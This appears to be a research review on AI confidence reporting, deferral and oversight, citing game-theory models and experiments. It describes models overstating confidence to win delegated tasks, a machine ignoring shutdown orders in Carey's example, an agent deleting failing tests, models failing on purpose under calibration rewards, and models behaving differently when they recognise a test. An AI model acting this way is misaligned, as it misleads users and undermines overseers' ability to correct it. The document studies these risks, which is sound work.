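The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. One remedy is *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. If eight of ten answers name Paris and two name Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats, regardless of how the answers are phrased. If all ten name Paris, it is zero. A model that is unsure which city is right could therefore reduce its semantic entropy to zero by always naming the one it slightly favours.

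A model's stated confidence often differs from its internal signals even when no strategy is involved. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the stated confidence of several models trained with human feedback was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that much smaller models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Classifiers that read the same models' hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gap between what a model states and what its activations indicate is therefore weak evidence of deliberate misreporting.

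### What an overstatement costs

A designer can try to make honesty pay with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its actual belief. A common one is the Brier score. If the model reports a probability r of being right, the penalty is (1 − r)² when it is right and r² when it is wrong. For a model that believes p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

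The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest at r = p. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6, its expected penalty is 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.28 if it reports 0.8. Overstating adds (0.2)² = 0.04 to the expected penalty.

If a report of 0.8 also lets the model act alone, and acting alone is worth more than 0.04 to it, the model gains by overstating its confidence. Training that rewards finished tasks and gives nothing for handing them over would produce this value, v, even in a model with nothing like ambition. The model gains by claiming 0.8 whenever its belief is less than √v below 0.8. With v = 0.09, every model with a belief between 0.5 and 0.8 claims 0.8, so a threshold meant for models that are at least 80% sure also admits models that are barely more than 50% sure.

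Checking every outcome is usually too expensive. If the overseer checks a random 10% of outcomes and applies the same penalties, overstating 0.6 as 0.8 raises the expected penalty by only 0.004. Even with v at 0.04, a model with a belief as low as 0.17 would now gain by claiming 0.8.

Checks meant to discourage a model from overstating its confidence also have to include tasks it handled alone. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns how reliable a model's confidence is from expert feedback, which it receives only for the tasks it defers. In such a system, a model that overstated its confidence enough to avoid deferral would never be penalized for it, because no expert would look at the answer.

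### How a designer can restore honesty

Infrequent checking is the easiest problem to fix. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the score by the probability of a check, so a report with a 10% chance of being checked carries ten times the penalty if it is checked, and the expected penalty for the overstatement returns to 0.04. The overseer has to randomly choose which reports to check after they arrive, regardless of what they contain.

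A model's incentive to report honestly also depends on its reward for unchecked reports. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) describes schemes that give a constant reward for any unchecked report, so the choice of report affects the reward only when the report is checked. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) considers a scheme that rewards unchecked agents according to the competence they claim, plus a constant. It proves that a common scoring rule then produces honest reports only if the overseer checks every agent.

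These repairs restore the penalty but leave v in place. In an example from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a mayor asks a forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so an ordinary scoring rule leaves her a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proves that honest reporting is optimal for every belief only if her payment equals a proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision. The designer must therefore also deduct v each time the model acts alone. The model's total payoff is then just the Brier score, and its best report is 0.6 again.

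The designer has to know v to do this exactly. If the deduction is 0.05 and acting alone is worth 0.06, a gain of 0.01 remains, and models up to 0.1 below the threshold still overstate their confidence. Boutilier also considers keeping the decision rule secret. Because the forecaster then can't be sure which report will change the decision, secrecy weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

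Making accuracy count for more also helps, but a model just under the threshold can still gain from a small exaggeration. With v at 0.04, a model gains by overstating its confidence when its belief is up to 0.2 below the threshold. Multiplying the Brier penalty by 100 shrinks that range to 0.02.

An overseer who can't charge for permission can raise the bar instead. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent that receives both a proper score and the value of permission to act. Suppose the overseer wants only models with a belief of at least 0.8 to act, and v is 0.01. The bar should then be at

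0.8 + √0.01 = 0.9

A model that believes 0.8 would lose 0.01 by claiming 0.9, the same amount it would gain from permission to act. Models with lower beliefs would lose more than they gain, so they report honestly and defer. Models with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 claim 0.9 and act. The overseer gets the right decisions from these inflated reports, but they will mislead anyone else who takes the 0.9 at face value, such as a clinician reading a triage score.

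No bar can keep out every model with a belief below 0.8 if v is larger than 0.04, because a model at 0.8 loses only (0.2)² = 0.04 even by claiming complete certainty. The overseer can still keep these models out by granting permission at random to only some of the models that claim certainty. If v is 0.16, granting it to a quarter of them reduces the expected value of claiming certainty to 0.04, which is low enough to keep out models below 0.8. However, three quarters of the models that should act then have to defer.

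A gentler rule would grant permission with probability equal to the reported confidence. With v at 0.04, a model would then overstate its confidence by 0.02 whatever its belief (as long as there is room below 1), and the overseer could subtract 0.02 to recover the model's actual confidence. But this rule lets a model with a 30% chance of success act about a third of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best rule for the overseer never has this straight-line form, so an overseer who wants the best decisions creates the incentive to misreport.

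They also name three obstacles to applying their results to deployed systems. The overseer must know how much the agent values permission relative to accuracy, which depends on the agent's training. The model covers only one encounter, and it reduces the agent's knowledge to one probability about one decision. Repeated encounters don't automatically restore honesty. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) proves this for a two-period game in which an agent earns a fee for every task it receives and only its reputation restrains it.

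### What strategic distortion requires

These calculations assume an agent that knows its chance of success and picks the most profitable report. For a real model to distort its signal strategically, four conditions have to hold:

- It prefers not to defer, because of its training or its goals.
- It knows the rule, at least roughly: someone reads the signal, and a high reading takes the task away. This is where situational awareness comes in.
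- It has an accurate enough view of its own uncertainty to tell which answers would trigger deferral.
- It can control the signal that the overseer reads.

A model that claimed 99% confidence every time would need no self-knowledge, but an overseer who compared its claims with outcomes would soon stop trusting them. Raising only the reports that fall slightly short of the threshold is harder to detect, but it requires the model to know which reports those are. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one half as large takes four times as many outcomes.

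Current evidence on this kind of self-knowledge is mixed at best. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted confident or doubtful wording into a model's partly finished reasoning and recorded whether the model then solved the problem itself or delegated it to a tool. Across 18 combinations of open-weight models and tasks, doubtful wording raised delegation by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with confident wording. But the changes fell on the right problems only 42% of the time, two points better than random selection, so the models' decisions to delegate hardly tracked what they could do unaided.

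*Blind training pressure*, which drives the blind exploitation described earlier, can arise without any of the first three conditions. It requires only that the uncertainty signal varies between outputs, that reward tends to be higher when the signal is lower, and that updates can change the signal. A deferral rule that operates during training can create such a reward. If the policy earns the task reward only when it acts without deferring, updates will favour whatever lowered the signal in those cases.

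Older experiments found that reward models can also create an incentive to appear less uncertain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gave a reward model statements with different expressions of confidence. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those with words of certainty 0.82, and those with words of doubt −1.86. The human annotators whose choices it examined were biased against expressions of doubt but had no preference for certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, even when the answers were otherwise identical.

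### Confidence in the wrong aim

A deferral rule can also fail when the model reports its uncertainty honestly. A coding agent might have learned to make tests pass, while its overseers want software that works. If it is 99% sure that deleting a failing test will achieve its aim, it reports 99%. Repeated samples agree, its activations show no sign of doubt, and a check on whether the tests pass confirms the forecast. Because the agent has no doubt about its aim either, the rule never refers the decision to anyone who might object.

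*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but may be unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth zero, so a rational human who knows the action's value, U, allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative.

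Suppose the robot believes that U is +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Its options are worth

- acting at once: 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5
- deferring: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Deferring is better by 0.9, the expected harm the human would prevent. If the robot is certain that U is +2, both options are worth 2, so it gains nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

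The difference grows once humans make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth 1.4 − 2.3e to the uncertain robot, so it still prefers to defer as long as e is below about 39%. To the certain robot, deferring is worth 2(1 − e), which is less than 2 for any error rate above zero. It will bypass even a very reliable human. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

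Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and its slope, π′, measures how strongly the human's choice responds to that value. P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how discerning the human is. If the human presses the switch at random, the slope is zero, so the first term is zero and only the loss remains.

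A robot with a high Δ is not always the better design, because bypassing the human is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

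### Can a good prior keep the doubt alive?

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's values are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they are not. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns a human's goals by observing what the human does. The off-switch game is based on this wider theory.) In the paper's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, while a safe one is worth 1.

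With a probability of 10%, a programming mistake flips a sign, and the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. It is still uncertain about θ and assigns the correct odds. But the risky action now appears to be worth either 2 or 54, so it seems better than the safe action or shutting down, whatever θ is. The machine therefore carries on when the human orders a shutdown. The human loses 50 in 5% of cases, an expected loss of 2.5, which outweighs everything the machine can gain in the other cases. The machine's uncertainty doesn't help because obeying the order seems worse for every value of θ it considers.

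One reply is that the prior should have included the possibility of such a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come close to this when they advise designers to represent the uncertainty in an agent's evaluations accurately. Carey's example can test the idea. Suppose the faulty machine gives probability ε to a flipped sign, and believes that the human orders a shutdown 99% of the time when continuing would do harm and 1% of the time when it would not. On the strength of one order, it should shut down if

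0.99 × 50 × ε/2 > 0.01 × (28 − 27ε)

The left side is the expected harm from continuing, and the right side is the expected benefit, each weighted by how likely the order would be in that case. The condition holds when ε is above about 1.1%. The true rate of the mistake is 10%, so a machine with an accurate prior would obey. If a second order counted as independent evidence, an ε of about 0.01% would be enough. With ε at zero, no number of orders would change the result.

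Carey answers that designers can't count on listing every mistake in advance. A machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and any practical approximation could contain its own errors.

He illustrates this with a safeguard that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The machine obeys the human for a trial period, then checks whether its model would have predicted the human's choices, and keeps deferring if the predictions were poor. If the machine's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, the machine will predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the check, and then always perform the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will ignore every later order to shut down.

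A well-chosen prior protects against the mistakes it covers, provided the machine updates correctly on the human's orders. If the prior doesn't cover a mistake, the machine is in the same position as an ensemble whose members all share an error. Widening the prior helps, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much uncertainty about the reward makes a system perform poorly.

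Carey prefers to make shutdown depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately. In his example, a machine with a hard-coded response to the shutdown order gives the human an expected value of 0.9, because the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. This works only if the machine can't avoid the module. When Carey lets the faulty machine take a route on which the human can't shut it down, it takes that route. Compensating it for the reward it would lose by shutting down fixes this if the route slightly lowers its reward, but fails if the route raises its reward even slightly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the same problem by giving safety its own rewards, which take priority over the task reward.

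## Do language models misstate their confidence when trust depends on it?

At least one language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, overstates its confidence when its instructions say that it earns a fee for being trusted. Arghal and colleagues showed this in a two-round delegation game. Because the instructions told the model to pursue the fee, the result doesn't show whether a model would do this unprompted. In other studies, models asked for help when doing so was sure to lose them points, and stated high confidence in wrong answers when they had nothing to gain from it.

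### A game in which only reputation restrains the agent

A user has a series of tasks. She can do a task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to try it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence before she decides. It earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. If she does the task herself, she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded.

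In the experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it herself subtracts 0.5 for effort, and delegating it to the agent subtracts a fee of 0.1. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. On average, she therefore gains 0.75 from delegating an easy task and 0.05 from delegating a hard one, compared with 0.5 from doing the task herself. She should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

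She is unsure whether the agent is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and reports whatever earns the most in fees. She is also unsure whether it is more able, finding 80% of tasks easy, or less able, finding only 20% easy. She updates both beliefs by Bayes' rule after each round.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. If strategic agents reported honestly and the user expected them to, every report of high confidence would come from an easy task. Since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, she would blame any failure on bad luck and trust the agent no less. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing by failing. In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it claims high confidence whenever that gets it the task.

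The risk of a damaged reputation can restrain this bluffing in the first round, but only if the user already suspects it. Suppose she thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being honest and a 50% chance of having high ability, and assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task. If the agent reports high confidence, she estimates a 62% chance of success, just enough for her to delegate. If it then fails, she puts the chance that it is honest at only 13%. The next time it reported high confidence, she would estimate only a 45% chance of success, so she stops delegating.

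A bluff on a hard task now has an 85% chance of costing the agent its next fee. The agent still bluffs on every hard task if the first round carries more than 46% of the weight in its total payoff. Below that, it bluffs on only some of them. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck. Below 46%, making the agent more patient doesn't reduce its bluffing. In equilibrium, it leads the user to forgive failures more often.

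Greater trust can remove an agent's reason not to bluff. A user who starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is capable will still be 75% sure of its honesty after a failed bluff. If it reported high confidence again, she would estimate a 78% chance of success and delegate to it again. A strategic agent with this reputation therefore bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future.

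The theory also allows agents to understate their confidence, but only when the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

### What gpt-oss-120b reported

Arghal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the agent's role and told it that it was strategic and highly capable. They explained the fee, how the user decides and what she currently believes, and instructed the model to maximize its total payoff. They also told it the true chance of success, 85% or 15%, so poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report. They combined 25 settings of the user's beliefs with four weights on the first round and collected about 4,000 reports.

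The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed less often than the theory predicts for a perfectly calculating agent. In 16 settings where such an agent would bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72%.

Before choosing, the model had to write down the payoff it expected from each report. These estimates were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to delegate after a high-confidence report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When its next fee was safe whatever happened, it expected to receive less than half of that fee. When its estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. It may therefore have held back from misleading the user because it misjudged her rather than because it was reluctant to mislead her. However, it could also have written its estimates to fit a choice it was already going to make.

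The rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. Across five versions that explained the game adequately, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks. The headline figure of 56% is the lowest of the five.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success. The researchers asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions both directly and inside the game, and collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

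| | Asked directly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but that is a poor measure of how much the model exaggerated, because only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from less accurate answers. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the game lowered accuracy. The drop remained when they shortened the prompt, lifted the limit on response length or removed the instruction to reason.

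The smaller gap between right and wrong answers matters more to a user, because it makes the reports less useful for deciding what to delegate. In the game, 56% of the model's reports were exactly 1.0. On questions where its direct confidence was below 0.6, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. Some of that rise is probably ordinary variation between two responses, because the researchers selected these questions for their low direct confidence.

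### How much the user loses

Arghal and colleagues estimate that this behaviour would make a trusting user lose 68% of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent. They calculated this from the model's measured bluffing rates, assuming a user who believes every report. No person played the game.

A simple case shows where a number of this size comes from. Compared with doing the task herself, delegating an easy task gains the user 0.25 and delegating a hard one loses her 0.45. If half of all tasks are easy, honest agents would gain her 0.125 per task. Now suppose that half of the agents are strategic and bluff on 56% of hard tasks. The average loss from accepting those bluffs is

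0.5 × 0.5 × 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.063

or about half of the possible gain. For the second round, the calculation assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task, which raises the loss to 90% of the gain. The average over both rounds is about 70%, close to the published figure, which covers all 100 settings.

About two thirds of the estimated loss comes from the second round, where the researchers assumed the model's behaviour instead of measuring it. The estimate rises to 85% with the prompt whose reports led to the largest losses.

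Even a sceptical user who knew exactly how often strategic agents bluff would still suffer 71% of the loss, because she could no longer tell from a report of high confidence which tasks are easy. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would be better off without an agent unless at least 64% of them were highly able.

### A stated incentive is not a hidden aim

In the first experiment, the prompt supplied all four conditions for strategic distortion: a reason not to defer, the rule, the chance of success and control of the signal. The model only had to work out that overstating its confidence would benefit it and then do so. The mathematics questions required the model to assess itself, but the prompt still gave it the incentive and a strategic role.

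The experiment therefore measures behaviour under a stated incentive. A model that follows instructions well would bluff here for the same reason it would play a dishonest salesman in a story if asked. It might never bluff when its instructions don't mention a fee. A useful comparison would keep the description of the fee and the user but leave out the strategic role and the order to maximize payoff. If the model still overstated its confidence, that would be stronger evidence about its own tendencies.

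The result still matters for deployed systems because a company paid per task could write such an incentive into its product. Arghal and colleagues note that a provider's instructions, which users may not see, can influence how much a model exaggerates.

It is unclear how far the finding generalizes, because all the reports came from one model and covered only the first round, and all the real questions were about mathematics. When the researchers repeated part of the first experiment with the model playing a less able agent, it bluffed 11 percentage points less often. Other models might bluff more or less, and a stronger one might judge the user's reactions more accurately.

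### Models that ask for help at a loss

If language models generally tried to keep tasks for themselves, we would expect them to ask for help too rarely. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that some ask even when doing so can only lower their score. Seven open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, could either answer a multiple-choice question or pass it to an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. Models lost a stated number of points for consulting the expert.

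In the condition with the largest deduction for consulting the expert, models lost at least 1.5 points per consultation. A model that consulted the expert therefore scored −0.5 or less even when the expert was correct, whereas answering wrongly on its own would have scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they responded weakly to everything else that should have mattered. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Adding a small cost for help made four models ask *more* often, by 12 to 14 points.

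Part of the problem seems to be arithmetic. You et al. gave the models their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, and asked whether answering or asking the expert would score higher on average. The models chose correctly on 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. When the prompt also supplied both expected scores, they chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7%. A model that can't make this comparison will struggle to adjust its confidence reports for gain.

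This evidence has its own limits when weighed against the Confidence Game. You et al. switched off the models' reasoning mode and read each decision from the probabilities of the response's first word, whereas the model in the Confidence Game could work through the payoffs before choosing. The failure is also not universal. In a broader test of 46 models, 28 clearly asked for help on more than 5% of questions at the highest cost, and 16 on more than half.

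An external rule for choosing between the model's answer and the expert's did better than the models' own decisions. On trivia questions, with Qwen3-32B as the expert, eight models scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question with such a rule. But a rule that used only each model's average accuracy did as well as one that used the model's stated confidence on each question.

*Nudgeability* showed that decisions to delegate can also depend more on inserted words of confidence or doubt than on competence. The effect was much larger in two bigger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, where inserting doubt rather than confidence raised delegation by 53 to 70 percentage points.

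This suggests that training could blindly reduce delegation. If training rewards confident wording, a model may write more confident sentences in its reasoning, and those sentences may make it delegate less. The researchers inserted the sentences themselves, so we don't yet know whether training produces this effect.

### High confidence with nothing to gain

In medical imaging, stated confidence can work badly even when no fee or reputation is involved. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on single slices from brain scans. The models reported whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and how confident they were. The researchers then tried every confidence threshold a clinic could set for accepting a model's answer.

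For patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold left even a small set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less for any of the eight models, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. At a 10% error rate, Gemma-4-12B could have handled 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could have handled more than 2.5%. The stated confidence of MedGemma-4B, which Google tuned for medicine, averaged 95%, but the model detected 42% of the abnormal slices.

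The main problem was that confidence depended more on which answer a model gave than on whether it was right. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.97 when it answered "yes", whether or not there was an abnormality, and about 0.91 when it answered "no". A threshold between those values mostly separates "yes" answers from "no" answers. Rescaling the confidence values to match average accuracy would not help, because the answers would keep the same ranking by confidence.

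Testing the models only on healthy people would have hidden how often they miss abnormalities. Every slice from a healthy volunteer counts as normal, so a model that rarely reports an abnormality looks accurate. Two of the models that did best on healthy brains were among those that missed the most abnormalities in patients.

The true error rates may be lower than reported. The reference labels counted surgical cavities and changes caused by treatment as abnormal, and the specialists who drew the labels used several types of scan, while each model saw only one slice. Claiming 95% confidence in a wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model is trying to avoid review.

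### Training a model to report calibrated confidence

Scoring rules that reward forecasters for honesty can also be used to train language models. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic score in *Rewarding Doubt*. If the model states a probability r of being right, its reward is log r when it is right and log(1 − r) when it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when r equals the true chance. The rule punishes overconfidence especially hard near certainty. A model that is 60% sure scores about 0.10 lower on average by claiming 80% than by reporting 60%, and about 1.18 lower by claiming 99%.

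Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on trivia questions with known answers, then tested on medical and common-sense questions without further training. The table shows two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Separation is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Separation before | Separation after |
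|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

On trivia, training almost eliminated the calibration error and left accuracy at 63%. The benefit carried over to medical questions, where calibration improved greatly. Calibration on common-sense questions didn't improve, although the model became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. All the models tested had 3 to 9 billion parameters.

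Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model answer first, then trained only the confidence report. Newer methods often train the answer and the confidence report together. One of them, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a scoring rule to the reward for a correct answer, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

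Joint training can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the reward then subtracts twice the Brier penalty. A model with a 30% chance of being right that honestly reports 0.3 can expect

0.3 − 2 × (0.3 × 0.7) = −0.12

A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states zero confidence scores exactly 0. If it makes an honest effort instead, with a chance p of being right, its expected score is p(2p − 1), so it does better by failing on purpose whenever p is below 50%. Subtracting the Brier penalty only once raises the expected score for honest effort to p², which removes the incentive to fail.

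Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on questions about text passages, after removing some of the passages. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% when training rewarded only correct answers, 20.3% with the single penalty and 9.6% with the double penalty. The double penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed it on another. The model answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

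These models would look well calibrated to an overseer who checked only whether confidence matched accuracy, because they had become reliably wrong on questions they might have answered correctly. Tan and colleagues also found that, among the reward schemes that didn't encourage deliberate errors, rewarding only correct answers generally left models the most overconfident. Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers can therefore produce overconfidence without directly rewarding it.

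These rewards don't remove a model's incentive to overstate its confidence when it has a stake in the decision. Under the logarithmic score, a model that is 60% sure still gains by claiming 80% if the claim also earns it permission worth more than 0.10. Raising the confidence threshold for permission would work better here than under the Brier score. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a claim approaches certainty, so a high enough threshold could deter underqualified models whatever the permission is worth. In practice, though, developers cap the penalty to keep training stable.

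*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests basing statements of confidence on a system's demonstrated performance on similar tasks. Users could then compare the model's own claim with its record, although they couldn't tell from an average record which individual answers are wrong.

Neither Bani-Harouni and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested whether their trained models stay honest when a prompt offers a fee for being trusted. The models might keep reporting accurately, since training never rewarded them for winning a task. But training also teaches a model to distinguish its likely successes from its likely failures, and a strategic model needs that ability to pick out the reports that fall just short of a threshold. Running the Confidence Game on the same model before and after calibration training would show which effect is stronger.

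## Could a model that knows it is assessed lower the signals it does not put into words?

A model that knows it is assessed might be able to lower its unspoken signals of uncertainty, but the evidence so far covers only parts of that ability. Recent language models often recognize when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. In experiments on introspection, models asked to strengthen or weaken an internal representation could do so to some extent. None of the experiments below tested whether a model makes its token probabilities, repeated samples or activations look more certain to keep a task.

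### How often models recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is one part of situational awareness. The simplest measure is how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own work, with another model simulating software tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work sessions, which came from a mix of models.

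Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of models mentioning being evaluated in six scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage. Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at the "max" setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at "xhigh". Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

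The trend has continued with later models and other developers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes the system card, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

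Written reasoning can miss awareness that a model doesn't mention, so Anthropic also looks for it in internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on the company's April 2026 system card, gives this breakdown for single turns of test conversations:

| Evidence that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In activations only | 6.5% |
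| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

About 86% of the turns with clear evidence of test awareness showed it only in the activations. But the activations gave no clear sign in most of the turns where the model did mention a test, so each measure misses some cases.

Later Anthropic models scored higher on a stricter measure, the share of transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the activations connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's system card and objects that the card gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

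### From recognizing a test to managing a signal

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with being tested in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model also mentioned being tested less often, but the suppression had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested.

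Other results show larger effects. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The test took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes a separate study of ten older or smaller models, in which compliance with a rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether the prompt said that answers might be monitored.

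These experiments measured choices a model makes openly, such as whether to cheat or follow a rule. To manage an uncertainty signal, a model would also have to work out what the overseer is measuring, and models often guess wrong. The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use.

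The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of this. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. The rate was 22.8% when the model assumed the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test and real sessions were only approximately matched. The models also suspected a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions, so behaviour meant for a test could appear in real use too.

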